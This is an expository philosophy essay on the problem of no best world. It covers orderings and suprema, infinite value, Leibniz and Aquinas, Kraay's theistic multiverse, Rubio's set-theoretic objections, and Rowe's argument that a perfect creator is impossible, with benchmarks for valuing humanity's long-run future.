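# The problem of no best world and futures with no maximum value

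## How a set of futures can lack a best member

The problem of no best world is how to judge and choose among possibilities when none is the best. It is an old topic in the philosophy of religion. Many believers hold that a perfect creator would make the best world it could, but it is far from clear that a best world exists. Economists and decision theorists face the same problem when every option has a better alternative. More recently, the problem has come up in work on how good humanity's long-run future could be.

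People who study humanity's future often measure it against its potential. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives two figures that he describes as close to his own views. Humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, and a future in which it survives will on average be less than 10% as good as the best feasible futures. If no feasible future is best, the second figure needs another benchmark. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse use a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Whether a substitute like that works depends on why there is no best future, and there are several quite different reasons why there might not be one.

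### Best options, maximal options and upper bounds

A betterness ordering is the relation "at least as good as" on a set of futures. One future is better than another if it is at least as good as the other and the reverse does not hold. Two futures are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. A value function gives each future a number, with higher numbers for better futures and the same number for equally good ones. For example, if futures A, B and C have values 3, 7 and 7, then B and C are equally good and both are better than A.

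A best option is one that is at least as good as every other option, so B and C are both best even though they tie. In *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, Brown and Nagasawa (2005) also define a stricter sense, in which the best option must be better than all the others. Neither B nor C is best in that sense, but they do not think the stricter sense matters much. Someone who can give to either of two famine charities that would do equal good surely does nothing wrong by giving to one of them.

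A best option is at least as good as every other, while a maximal option is one that no other option beats. The two are equivalent for A, B and C, but they can differ when some options can't be compared. Suppose one future scores 9 for happiness and 4 for freedom, another scores 4 and 9, and a third scores 2 and 2, and there is no fact about how much happiness makes up for a loss of freedom. The first two futures each beat the third, but neither is at least as good as the other, so both are maximal and neither is best. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, complains that writers on ethics often overlook this distinction and wrongly treat reasoning as unfinished until it has produced a best option.

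An upper bound of a set is a number that no value in the set exceeds. If three futures have values of 3, 7 and 7, then 7, 8 and 100 are all upper bounds. The smallest upper bound, 7, is called the least upper bound or supremum, and two of the futures have that value. A set containing every value below 7 and nothing else also has a supremum of 7, but it has no best member. For every value in the set, there is a higher one, so 6.9 is followed by 6.99, then 6.999, and so on without reaching 7.

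### Four ways for the best to go missing

The simplest case is a set of futures with values 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. Brown and Nagasawa find it plausible that possible worlds are like this. They see no logical limit on how many sentient beings a world could contain, so for any world full of happy creatures there is a better one with a few more. There may also be no limit on how happy each creature could be. Philosophers of religion call the result the no-best-world thesis, which holds that for every world a creator could make actual, there is a better one it could make actual instead. Aiming for "nearly the best" makes no sense in such a series, because a future worth a million has as much room above it as a future worth 1. Anyone who has to choose needs another standard, such as a level that counts as good enough.

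The values 1 − 1/n, which run 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, also have no best member, because each is followed by a better one. But here the supremum is 1, so a choice can be close to it. The hundredth member and all later ones are within a hundredth of 1. The chooser can make the loss from stopping as small as they like, so accepting any value within a set tolerance of 1 is an adequate remedy.

When a series of options keeps improving towards a limit, the option at that limit may not have the value that the series approaches. Brown and Nagasawa give the example of a car with failed steering, 50 metres from a bystander who cannot move. It will stop in time only if the driver brakes while still more than 20 metres away, but the further it has travelled, the less likely its brakes are to fail. So braking at 30 metres is better than braking at 40, 21 is better than 30, 20.5 is better than 21,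 and there is no best distance. Braking at exactly 20 metres is too late, so a driver who chose 20 because the options improve towards it would hit the bystander. Brown and Nagasawa concede that the case has the marks of a real paradox, but they insist, rightly it seems, that a driver who brakes at 21 metres does not act wrongly.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On Infinite Ethics*, compares the sum 1 + 1 + 1 and so on with a sum in which every term is a million. Both totals are infinite, so the two worlds tie if only totals count, yet the second seems better. Such a tie gives the set too many best members rather than none, since every future with an infinite total is at least as good as every other future. Nick Bostrom, in *Infinite Ethics*, describes the consequence for classical hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that people ought to maximise the total of pleasure over pain. If pleasure and pain are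 already infinite, no act changes the total, so all acts rank equally.

Sometimes comparing total values gives no answer at all. Rubio (2019), in *In Defense of No Best World*, compares a world containing God and two delicious apples with a world containing God and two rotten ones. He gives God infinite value, each good apple 3 and each rotten apple −2. Both totals are infinite, and ordinary arithmetic leaves infinity minus infinity undefined. A good-enough threshold or a tolerance would not solve this problem; the method of comparison has to change. Rubio proposes subtracting item by item and then adding up the differences. Each good apple differs from its rotten counterpart by 5. If the two infinite items cancel, which requires a number system where an infinite number minus itself is zero, the world with the good apples is better by 10.

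Even when worlds are compared item by item, there may still be no best world. A world with a million units in every place beats a world with one, a world with two million beats a world with a million, and so on without end. Not everyone accepts this way of ranking worlds. In *Infinite Value and the Best of All Possible Worlds*, Climenhaga (2018) argues from infinite value to nearly the opposite conclusion, that if God exists then no world surpasses ours. Much of Rubio's reply is about which ranking rule to use.

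The last case is incomparability. Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who can stop one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may think as hard as anyone could and still conclude that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person chooses between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinetist. Neither career seems better, and they do not seem equal either.

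*Incommensurability, Incomparability, and God's Choice of a World* (Kraay 2011) gives a test for whether such cases are ties. It uses Mann's story of Teresa, who must choose between serving the dying poor in Calcutta and singing opera. If the two lives were exactly equal, one more outstanding performance of *Tosca* would make opera the better life. That seems absurd, so the lives are not equal. The same reasoning applies to whole worlds that contain them.

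Sen's remedy is to take any maximal option, so Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not work out which of two haystacks was better, should have eaten from either one. Sen (1997) also points out, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, that people may have to choose before they have finished judging the options. Kraay works from the assumption that only a fact about how the options compare can make it rational to choose one of them, which leaves no rational ground for choosing between incomparable worlds. For a human chooser, I think Sen's answer is more sensible, since refusing to choose is often worse than either option. Kraay's worry has more force for a being that is supposed to have a sufficient reason for everything it does.

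Sen calls a gap in a ranking tentative if more information would close it. Other gaps would remain however much anyone learned. These make it hard to express value in fractions, because things that can't be compared don't fit on a single numerical scale. MacAskill assumes that the betterness ordering has no gaps, and he admits that this is a very substantive assumption. He also cites a result by Erik Carlson that some orderings with gaps still allow measurement by ratios, so fractions may still be usable in some cases.

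### When a best member must exist

A finite set of futures always has a best member if the ordering is complete and transitive. Complete means that of any two futures, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. We can find a best member by going through the futures one at a time, each time keeping the better of the one we hold and the next, or either if they tie. Completeness guarantees that we can always compare the two. Transitivity guarantees that the last one kept is at least as good as all those discarded earlier. Without transitivity, even a set of three futures can lack a best member. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, then each future is worse than one of the others.

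An infinite set of futures must meet further conditions to guarantee a best member. *On the Existence of Greatest Elements and Maximizers* (Quartieri 2022) traces the standard result to work by Alexander Wallace in the 1940s. In the version for value functions, a best member exists whenever the set is nonempty and compact and the value function is upper semicontinuous.

A set of points on a line, or in any space with finitely many dimensions, is compact if it is bounded and contains every point that its members get arbitrarily close to. One example is the household budget, which *Existence of maximals via right traces* (Quartieri 2021) uses to explain why economists care about the question. With limited money and a positive price on every good, the affordable baskets form a compact set. If one good is free, they no longer do, because a shopper could take unlimited amounts of it. Upper semicontinuity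 allows value to jump up at a limit but not to drop. If a sequence of options approaches a final option, and every option in the sequence has a value at or above some level, the final option's value must also be at or above that level.

The set of values 1, 2, 3 and so on is not compact because it is unbounded. The set of values 1 − 1/n is not compact because it excludes its limit, 1. Adding a future worth exactly 1 makes that set compact, with the new future as its best member. The braking car shows why compactness alone is not enough. Adding the distance of 20 metres to the driver's options makes the set compact, but the value collapses at exactly that point, so upper semicontinuity fails and there is still no best distance. Incomparable options violate completeness, and so do infinite totals whose difference is undefined. Infinite totals that tie violate none of these conditions, so a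 best member exists, but it does not help anyone choose between them.

Incomparability is a less serious problem than the other causes, because a set with incomparable options can still have a maximal member. Bergstrom (1975) proved in *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets* that a continuous relation without cycles has a maximal member on any compact set, even if the relation is incomplete.

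### Possible worlds and achievable futures

Whether there is a best member depends on what the set includes. Philosophers of religion already narrow the set. Kraay (2008), in *Creation, Actualization, and God's Choice Among Possible Worlds*, considers only the worlds that God could make actual, which Alvin Plantinga argues do not include every possible world. Kraay distinguishes three views: there is one unsurpassable world, as Leibniz held; for every world there is a better one; or infinitely many worlds are tied for best.

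Achievable futures, the ones that humanity or its successors could bring about, are a much smaller set again. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies that our civilisation could affect at 20 billion. Suppose that value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use, and that the best use of one galaxy is worth 1. Then there is no best possible world, because a bigger universe could always be better. But no achievable future can be worth more than 20 billion, so there may be a best achievable future.

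Considering only achievable futures may still not yield a best one, because a ceiling on their value guarantees a supremum but not a future that reaches it. If people could keep refining the use of the same matter forever, with smaller and smaller gains, achievable value might approach 20 billion without reaching it. If there are only finitely many relevantly different arrangements, and the ordering is complete and transitive, one of them must be best. Restricting the set also doesn't make two incomparable achievable futures comparable. It could even remove the best member, if nobody can bring about the best possible world and achievable futures approach it without reaching it.

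### Why a fraction needs a zero and a unit

Even if there were a best future, whether another future was a tenth as good would depend on where zero is set. The value functions that MacAskill uses fix how differences in value compare, but not the zero point or the size of the unit. Temperature scales also differ in both, so 20 is twice 10 in Celsius, but the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. MacAskill therefore sets extinction at 0 and his benchmark future at 1. A future is then worth a tenth if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the benchmark and a 90% chance of extinction.

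A scale for the value of futures does not strictly need a best future. Extinction can set the zero, and any future better than extinction can be the benchmark that sets the unit. But the choice of benchmark changes how other futures score. If extinction is worth 0 and the possible futures are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, a future worth 5 is half as good as a benchmark worth 10 and a twentieth as good as a benchmark worth 100.

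## Is there a best possible world?

The best-known argument that there is a best possible world, from Leibniz's *Theodicy* (1710), starts from God's nature rather than from a comparison of worlds. In section 8, Leibniz wrote that supreme wisdom joined to infinite goodness can only choose the best, because choosing a smaller good over a bigger one is a kind of evil. If there were no best among the possible worlds, God would not have produced any. Since a world exists and Leibniz believed that God produced it, he concluded that there is a best possible world and that we live in it.

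Leibniz's crucial step from "no best world" to "no world at all" rests on the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that nothing happens without a reason why it is so and not otherwise. In section 196 he considers the possibility that worlds get better without end. He writes that a God who picked one of them would be like a God who decided to make a sphere with no reason for giving it any particular size. Whatever size he chose, nothing would explain why the sphere was not bigger. God would also have no reason to prefer one of two equally good worlds, so Leibniz needs there to be exactly one best world.

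Leibniz considers the objection that for any creature there could be a more perfect one, so it seems that for any world there could be a better one. He answers in section 195 that what holds for a single creature need not hold for the universe, which is infinite because it extends through all future eternity. He is right that the whole may differ from its parts, but another infinite universe could still be better. One happy being in every century forever adds up to infinite happiness, and two in every century forever still seems better. Leibniz also says that his opponents cannot prove that there is always a better possible world. That may be so, but his own proof to the contrary depends entirely on the premise that God created a world.

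Near the end of the book, in section 416, Leibniz illustrates the claim with a story. A priest named Theodorus dreams that the goddess Pallas leads him through a palace in which every hall holds a possible world. In each hall Sextus Tarquinius, whose crime brought down the kings of Rome, lives a different life. The halls form a pyramid and become more beautiful towards the top, where a single hall holds the actual world, in which Sextus commits his crime. The pyramid has no base, because below every world there is a worse one. On the no-best-world thesis, the pyramid would instead have a base and no top, just as the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on have a lowest member but no highest. The only reason Pallas gives for the pyramid having a top is that otherwise God would not have created anything. Someone who is surer that every world has a better one above it than that God exists can reverse the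 argument and conclude that God does not exist, as the philosopher William Rowe did.

### The case for endless improvement

More than four centuries before Leibniz, Thomas Aquinas denied that God's work was the best possible. In an article of his *Summa Theologiae* headed *Whether God can do better than what He does?*, he distinguishes two kinds of goodness. One is part of what a thing is, as rationality is part of being human. God cannot increase this kind, just as God cannot make the number four larger without turning it into another number. The other kind goes beyond what a thing is, as wisdom and virtue do in a human being, and God can increase it. Aquinas adds that for any given thing, God can make something else that is better.

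Aquinas says that the universe as a whole could not be better with the things it now contains, because its goodness lies in its order. Improving one thing alone would spoil that order, as overtightening one string of a harp spoils the melody. But he also says that God could add things, or make other things, which would make a different and better universe.

Keltz (2016), in *Aquinas and the Problem of No Best World*, explains why Aquinas thought God could always make a better world. For Aquinas, God creates in order to communicate God's own goodness, and no finite world can do that completely. Keltz borrows Norman Kretzmann's comparison to someone trying to draw a perfectly straight, infinitely long line with pencil dots. More dots in the right places make a better picture, so there is no best picture. A world can still be perfect in the sense that everything in it serves its purpose, to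 whatever degree God decides on. Leibniz would surely have asked why God decided on that degree and not a higher one, but Aquinas, as Keltz reads him, leaves it to God's free choice.

Modern philosophers who deny that there is a best possible world usually argue that more happy beings could always be added. Kraay, Chantler and Lougheed survey several versions of the argument in *God and Possible Worlds*. In 1974 Alvin Plantinga suggested that for any world of happy people there could be another with more very happy people, so there might be no best world. Richard Swinburne concluded that there is none. George Schlesinger argued from the quality of lives instead of their number. He thought that the desirability of a creature's state depends on what kind of being it is and how far it gets what it wants, and that this desirability has no upper limit. Bruce Reichenbach argued that there is always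 a better world, whether a world's goodness lies in variety or in pleasure and happiness. David Basinger replied that an omniscient God could identify the best world even if human beings cannot. Reichenbach gave the good answer that not even an omniscient being can identify the largest whole number.

A similar argument proves less. Climenhaga quotes the philosopher R. M. Perkins, who imagines a world exactly like ours except that a neighbour's Irish terrier has a slightly less painful toothache. That world seems better, so ours is not the best. But the dog's pain can't fall below zero, so the example gives no reason to think that every world has a better one.

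Brown and Nagasawa ask what would follow from a rule against creating anything less than the best. If worlds improve without end, or if they form a circle in which each is better than the next and the last is better than the first, the rule would forbid creating anything. A tie for first place would have the same result, but only if "best" means better than every other world.

Brown and Nagasawa find this result only mildly odd for the circle but highly counter-intuitive for the endless series. They compare worlds with islands, whose attractions, such as palm trees and coconuts, have no built-in maximum. They do not claim to have proved that worlds are like islands in this respect. They allow that someone might show there must be a best world, though they think this would be hard.

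### Does adding good always improve a world?

The addition argument fails if one more happy being does not always make a world better. Leibniz thought that more of the same could be worthless. In section 124 of the *Theodicy*, he remarks that Midas was less rich when he had only gold, and that nobody sensible would want a library of a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil. He calls multiplying one thing only "superfluity, and poverty too". If repetition adds nothing, a world that already contained every kind of good could not gain from having more of each.

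But a second happy person has a life of her own, which is good for her whether or not somebody else has one just like it. Leibniz's examples, such as a second copy of Virgil, are convincing because they involve a single owner, who has little use for a duplicate.

A better reason for doubt is that one good can get in the way of another. Lloyd Strickland, whose criticism appears in the survey by Kraay and colleagues, objects that Plantinga and Swinburne look at a single good and ignore how increasing it might reduce others. Suppose that each happy being adds 1 to the value of a world, but that n beings together take away n²/100 by disturbing its order. Fifty beings give 50 − 25 = 25, and sixty give 60 − 36 = 24. Fifty is the best number, even though each being's happiness is good. So even if one good has no maximum, the value of worlds may still have one.

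Defenders of Swinburne could reply that God could put the extra people in a separate universe, where they would disturb nobody. This would avoid crowding and most other kinds of interference. Separation would not help if the order or simplicity of the whole matters in its own right, because a collection of universes with different laws is less simple than one universe. Each added good could also be worth less than the one before. But as long as every addition is worth something, there is always a better world, so Leibniz needs the gains to stop altogether.

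Grover (1999) imagines a world of a billion very happy people, then adds billions more whose lives are barely worth living. By Swinburne's reasoning, this addition makes the world better. Evening out the happiness, so that the worse-off gain more than the better-off lose, seems to improve it again. Repeating these two steps leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller and much happier one. Daniel Cohen makes the same objection, giving the example of ten trillion such lives outranking a billion happy ones. Grover thinks the addition argument succeeds only if one accepts this conclusion, unless some world is so full of value that nobody can add to it, as he takes Leibniz to have held.

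Accepting the no-best-world thesis does not seem to require believing that adding barely tolerable lives improves a world. The thesis is only that for every world there is a better one, and the better one can contain extra people who are as happy as anyone already there. Bruce Langtry put forward a version of the argument that he thought avoided Parfit's paradox, although he suspected that it rested on a different mistake, the assumption that whatever is good for the parts is good for the whole.

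People who judge a world by its average happiness will not accept even the safer version, because adding people who are as happy as the average leaves the average unchanged. For them, worlds can improve forever only if happiness can rise forever, as Schlesinger claimed it can. So the case against a best world requires that either the number of good lives or their quality can increase without limit, and that the increase does not do more harm than good. The number of good lives seems likely to meet both conditions, at least for anyone who thinks each new happy life adds some value.

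### A world with every good universe in it

The most direct way to defend the claim that there is a best world is to describe one, as Kraay (2010) does in *Theism, Possible Worlds, and the Multiverse*. He distinguishes universes from worlds. A universe is a collection of things that share a single space and time and have no causal contact with anything physical outside it. A world is everything there is, so it can contain many universes. Kraay assumes that there is a threshold of goodness above which a universe is worth creating. He argues that an unsurpassable God would create and sustain every universe above that threshold and no others. He calls the resulting world the theistic multiverse.

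Any world other than the theistic multiverse would have to leave out a universe that is worth creating or include one that is not. Kraay thinks either difference would make that world worse, so he concludes that the theistic multiverse is the one best world.

The plan is ingenious because it works even if every universe could be surpassed by a better one. Suppose there are universes worth 1, 2, 3 and so on. None of them is the best, but a world can contain them all, and nobody can improve that world by adding a better universe, because it already contains every one. The plan also means that finding faults in our universe does not prove that the world as a whole could be better. A critic would have to show that our universe falls below the threshold.

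Kraay relies on the same premise as Swinburne, that adding something good makes a world better. He compares a world of a thousand good universes, ranked from 1 to 1,000, with a world that has only those ranked 101 to 1,000. If the ranks are also the universes' values, the first world has an average of 500.5 and the second has an average of 550.5. Kraay still prefers the first, because adding the missing hundred universes would improve the second. He also rejects the suggestion that a bad universe might improve the whole, as a dissonant chord can improve a piece of music, because he holds that universes have no effect on one another. Unlike Swinburne, he thinks a world can reach a point where nothing good is left to add.

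One difficulty is that some good universes exclude each other. Climenhaga describes a version of this objection from Michael Almeida's work. If our universe is worth creating, so presumably is one in which Climenhaga had oatmeal for breakfast this morning instead of toast. But he cannot be in both universes, so God cannot create both. Tom Talbott and Peter van Inwagen put a similar objection to Kraay, who had allowed only lookalikes of a person to appear in other universes. Kraay answers that if God exists, the theistic multiverse is the only possible world, so there are no further universes in which the person herself could have lived. This rescues the argument but has serious drawbacks. If only one world is possible, nothing could have gone differently, and calling that world the best possible means little because there are no others to compare it with.

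Rubio suggests a less drastic solution, then shows that it creates a worse problem. God could fill the multiverse with duplicates of the good universes, so that nobody would have to be in two places. But if a universe can have one duplicate, it can have two, or infinitely many, and more good universes make a better world. This leaves the question of how many duplicates there should be.

Rubio's answer uses cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets and can be infinite. Georg Cantor proved that there is no largest cardinal number, because every set has more subsets than members. A set with 3 members has 2³ = 8 subsets, and a set with κ members has 2^κ subsets, where κ is any cardinal number, finite or infinite. So if a multiverse has κ duplicates of each good universe, a multiverse with 2^κ duplicates of each is better. To escape this, Kraay would need too many duplicates for any cardinal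 number to measure.

Rubio argues that a collection with a universe for every cardinal number is impossible. He adopts the axiom that all things that are not sets, such as tables, people and universes, together form a set. If there were a universe for every cardinal number, then by another standard axiom the cardinal numbers would also form a set. There would then be a largest cardinal number, but Cantor proved that there is none.

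Kraay does not allow exact duplicates, because he holds that universes alike in every respect are the same universe. Rubio replies that near-duplicates are enough. The mathematician Kurt Gödel might have had any cardinal number as his favourite, so for every cardinal number there is a possible universe that differs from some good one only in Gödel's preference and other trivial details. For people who doubt that Gödel's preferences could range so widely, Rubio points out that some particles can share a location, so a universe could have a stack of any number of them in an unimportant spot. All these universes are as good as the original, so all belong in the theistic multiverse, and they are again too many to exist together.

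Kraay's supporters could reject the axiom and say that some things that are not sets are still too numerous to form one. Rubio defends the axiom by pointing out that mathematicians think of sets as built in stages from things that are not sets, so all of those things should be available at the first stage. Kraay's supporters could instead say that the number of possible universes is limited, but they would then have to explain why the limit falls where it does. Neither reply is absurd, but Kraay's argument requires that all the universes worth creating could exist together, and Rubio gives good reasons to doubt that they could.

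### A world that is already infinitely good

Climenhaga argues that God would never stop creating people, without assuming that God creates every good universe. If God made the first people out of love or a desire for their company, the same motive would remain after ten billion people or a hundred billion. Climenhaga also assumes that everyone lives forever in an afterlife and eventually becomes morally perfect and enjoys full communion with God. Each life is then infinitely good, and there are infinitely many such lives, so both the total and the average value are infinite.

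These are large assumptions. Climenhaga addresses them mainly to people who argue that God could have improved the world by creating more people or reducing suffering. He says that anyone who thinks a good God would want more happy people should expect God to keep creating people and to make them happy in the end.

Climenhaga then considers how anyone could improve such a world. Bradley Monton, who criticises the multiverse defence in *Against Multiverse Theodicies* (2010), holds that adding people with good lives makes a world better, provided that everyone already in it still exists and their lives stay as good. Climenhaga is willing to grant this but doubts that it applies, because God may not yet have decided whom to create, in which case there is no definite set of people to add to.

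Another of Climenhaga's doubts is about what makes someone the person she is. If it is her genetic code, there are no more possible people than whole numbers, because each code is finite, and God could create all of those people. If it is everything about her, including her place in the order of creation, then a world with an extra person may contain entirely different people rather than the same people plus one. There may also be too many possible people to count with any cardinal number. In that case, Climenhaga says, it is at best unclear whether God could always have created more people than God did.

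The other way to improve a world is to improve the lives already in it. As Rubio summarises the argument, Climenhaga replies that a life of infinite value cannot become more valuable. Comparing particular experiences instead of whole lives is difficult because it is hard to say which experience in one world corresponds to which in another. Climenhaga concludes that if God exists, no world is better than ours. Other worlds may be equal to ours or incomparable with it, so ours would be a maximal option but perhaps not a best one.

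A shorter argument also leads from infinite value to an unsurpassable world. *God, Evil, and Infinite Value* starts from Mark Johnston's view that God's value exceeds every infinite cardinal number. If God exists in every possible world, and each world's value includes God's, then all possible worlds are equally good. Preventing every evil in history would then not improve the world. This is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt any method that ranks infinitely valuable worlds by their total value.

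Rubio rejects totals for this reason among others. His method of subtracting item by item, which he used for the two worlds with apples, also works when the worlds contain different people. Someone who is missing from a world counts as 0 there. Suppose one world has infinitely many people with lives worth 10 each, including a man called Raul. A second world has everyone in the first except Raul, plus Lora and Terrence, whose lives are also worth 10 each. The people who are in both worlds cancel out, Raul's absence subtracts 10, and Lora and Terrence add 20, so the second world is better by 10. This is so even though both worlds have the same infinite number of people and the second lacks someone who is in the first.

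Rubio uses the same method to argue that an infinitely good life could have been better. He imagines a man called Clarence who ate a mediocre strawberry on his first birthday, long before he reached the infinite happiness of being with God. In another world the strawberry tasted wonderful, and nothing else important was different. Rubio compares the two lives experience by experience. The infinite parts match and cancel out, so the only difference left is that one birthday was slightly better. If nobody else's life is worse, the world with the better strawberry is the better world.

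Rubio applies the set theory he used against Kraay to the number of people. However many people God creates, their number cannot exceed every cardinal number, so there could always have been more. He thinks this holds even if nobody can yet say who the future people will be, because however things turn out, the result will be one complete way for things to be, with a definite number of people.

Rubio's method cannot rank every pair of worlds. Suppose two worlds each contain infinitely many people with lives worth 10, and nobody lives in both. The differences between the worlds are endless gains and losses of 10, and their sum depends on the order in which we add them. This limit does not help Climenhaga much, because a single better world is enough to refute him, and the strawberry example is hard to explain away. He would have to insist that a nicer first birthday could not improve an infinitely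 good life, though it seems that only the number he uses to represent the life's value would stay the same.

Rubio says he has not given a positive argument that there is no best world, but his replies to Climenhaga come close to one. If there could always have been more people, and if adding a good life that leaves everyone else as well off always improves a world, then for every world there is a better one. Someone who agrees with Aquinas about the harp can deny that such an addition always improves a world, because a new string might spoil the melody even if every other string stays in tune.

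## Can a perfect being exist if every world can be improved on?

Leibniz inferred from God's existence that there is a best possible world, while Rowe argued that God does not exist because there is no best world. Rowe relied on the principle that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, then there could be a being morally better than it. Suppose, as Aquinas thought, that for every world God could create, there is a better one God could create. Then whatever world God created, there could be someone morally better than God. But nobody could be morally better than a perfect being, so no perfect being creates a world.

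In a passage van Inwagen quotes in *Improvable Creations* (2024), Rowe finds nothing impossible in the idea of God, or in the idea that for every world there is a better one. But he thinks they cannot both be true if God creates a world. God could not avoid the problem by creating nothing, because Rowe thinks it is better to create a world than not to.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

Rowe's principle goes straight from a fact about a world to a verdict on its maker. Kraay (2005), in *William L. Rowe's A Priori Argument for Atheism*, splits this into two steps, one from the product to the action and one from the action to the agent. Kraay (2010), in *The Problem of No Best World*, then presents the argument as four claims that cannot all be true:

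- The no-best-world thesis is true of the worlds that God could make actual.
- If what a being produces in making a world actual could have been better, then, other things being equal, its action could have been better.
- If that action could have been better, then, other things being equal, the being itself could have been better.
- There could be a being that is essentially unsurpassable in power, knowledge, goodness and rationality.

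"Essentially" means that the being could not exist without being unsurpassable. The first claim implies that God's product could always have been better. The two middle claims then imply that God's action, and therefore God, could have been better, which contradicts the last claim. Someone who accepts the no-best-world thesis must therefore reject one of the other three claims. Logic alone does not determine which, but Rowe rejects the last.

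Rowe's argument differs from the problem of evil because it uses no facts about suffering. It would work even if evil were impossible and every world were delightful, as long as there was always a better one. Its conclusion is also stronger. Arguments from evil try to show that God does not exist, or probably doesn't, given the suffering we see, while Rowe's argument, if it works, shows that a perfect being could not have existed. But this stronger conclusion makes the argument easier to resist. As Kraay (2005) points out in *Theistic Replies to the A Priori Argument for Atheism*, a believer does not have to prove that God exists, and only needs better grounds for thinking a perfect being possible than Rowe has for his two steps.

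Robert Adams held that God could rightly create a lesser world even if a best one were available. Lougheed, introducing a set of articles on God's choice of a world, separates that question from the one that matters here, which is what God may do when there is no best world.

### What supports Rowe's principle?

Rowe calls his principle a necessary truth but admits that he is far from proving it. He argues, in part, that a being that creates a lesser world does less good than it could, and that a being that knowingly does less good than it could is not the best possible being. Langtry (2006), in *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds*, replies that "doing less good" can mean either getting worse results or acting less well. The first premise is true if the phrase means getting worse results, and the second is true if it means acting less well. The argument therefore works only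 if better results always come from better actions, which many moral theories deny. If God could create the better world only by violating an important duty, people who believe in such duties would say that God acts better by creating the lesser one.

That objection has limited force against Kraay's version, which includes the qualifier "other things being equal". Langtry himself agrees that, with this qualifier, someone who intentionally brings about the better state of affairs acts better. The question is whether an endless series of better options can make other things unequal.

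Leftow (2005), in *No best world*, sets out Rowe's more interesting argument, which is about standards, using two creators. One judges a world good enough to create. The other has much higher standards, rejects that world and creates a better one. Rowe takes a creator's standards to show how good the creator is, so he concludes that the second creator is better. If worlds improve without end, there could always be another creator with still higher standards. Leftow answers that a creator might accept a lesser world while having the best possible standards. Unless we have reason to prefer Rowe's explanation of the choice to this one, he says, the argument does not make Rowe's principle more likely than not.

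Rowe also accuses believers of inconsistency because many of them say that God would have to create the best world if there were one, but drop this demand when there isn't. Kraay is unconvinced, since much of what seems obvious about finite sets is false of infinite ones. This reply is fair, because no one can choose the best when there is no best.

### Assuming that a perfect being is possible

In an earlier paper (1996), Langtry attacked the step from product to action. A being that is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good cannot act better than it does. So if such a being is possible and worlds improve without end, it could have created a better world without acting any better. Thomas Morris similarly attacked the step from action to agent. Doing good might make an agent good, as Aristotle thought, but Morris says this applies only to beings that can grow morally, and a perfect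 being cannot. Good actions might instead express an agent's goodness. Morris replies that if there is no best world, no choice of world could perfectly express an unsurpassable character, so an imperfect expression is not a flaw.

Kraay charges both with assuming what Rowe denies. Rowe's argument supposes that a perfect being is possible and derives a contradiction. If a perfect being is possible, one of Rowe's two steps must be false, but that possibility needs to be argued for. Kraay also objects that Rowe gives no independent argument for the two steps in the paper where he first makes the case, and he calls the result a stalemate.

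The charge seems right about Langtry's early argument and Morris's point on moral growth, but it is less fair to Morris's point about expression. We don't have to assume that any character is perfect to doubt that a finite choice always reveals the full extent of a character. Dean Zimmerman later developed this doubt into a separate objection.

### Failing at an impossible task

William Hasker argues that nobody is at fault for something they could not possibly have avoided. If there is no best world, God cannot create one, and both sides agree that this is no fault in God. God also cannot create a world that God could not have improved on, so Hasker concludes that creating a world that could have been better is no fault either.

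Kraay answers that failing to create the best world is different from failing to create a better one. If there is no best world, creating it is not a task, just as drawing a square circle is not a task. But it is always possible to do better than one did. If God created a world worth 100, God could have created one worth 101.

Kraay is right that whichever world God created, God could have created a better one. Hasker is also right that the same complaint could be made about any world God created. Rowe tried to answer Hasker by distinguishing the general defect of creating an improvable world from the particular defect of creating one world when a better one was available. Kraay defends Rowe's argument here but does not think this distinction works. He tends to agree with Hasker that if a kind of action is not wrong, a particular action is not wrong merely for being of that kind.

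Kraay also denies that unavoidable failings are always innocent. Suppose that some free creatures would do wrong at least once in any world that contained them. They could not have avoided all wrongdoing, but their wrongdoing still counts against them. But each of their misdeeds, such as a theft, is wrong in itself. Rowe needs to show that creating a splendid world instead of a more splendid one is also wrong in itself, which is not obvious.

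In *Response to Hasker*, Rowe (2005) says that a being who faces an unending series of better and better worlds and deliberately creates the least good of them is not a supremely perfect creator. That is hard to deny, but it only shows that some choices reveal a defect. A host with unlimited food who gives a hungry guest a single crumb is mean, but it does not follow that a host who serves an enormous dinner is also mean because the dinner could have been bigger. Hasker can condemn the creator of the least good world for being stingy, which is a different complaint from saying that the creator could have done better.

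Rowe's stronger reply is that his argument requires only that someone better be possible, not that anyone be at fault. A woman who gives a third of her income to charity is not to blame for keeping the rest, but another with the same income who gives half may still be the better person. So even if Hasker has shown that God would be blameless, he has not shown that God would be unsurpassable. To show that, he would have to explain why someone who makes a better world need not be a better maker.

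### Results that a creator does not control

According to Leftow, the arguments for Rowe's principle assume that a creator fully controls how much good comes of creating. He imagines two equally rich and generous people who each try to hand a needy friend a bag containing £1,000. One has cerebral palsy and loses hold of the bag, and the wind scatters the money. The other person's friend gets the full £1,000. The second attempt has a much better result, but the person who made it is no more generous. Philosophers call this moral luck, meaning that things outside people's control affect what they deserve praise or blame for.

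God could have moral luck too, if creatures have libertarian free will, meaning that nothing determines what they choose. Two equally good creators could then do the same thing and end up with different worlds because their creatures chose differently. In the second part of his article, *No best world: creaturely freedom* (2005), Leftow argues that libertarian free will is enough to block Rowe's argument. Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder reduce God's control in another way, by having God choose at random among the worlds above a threshold.

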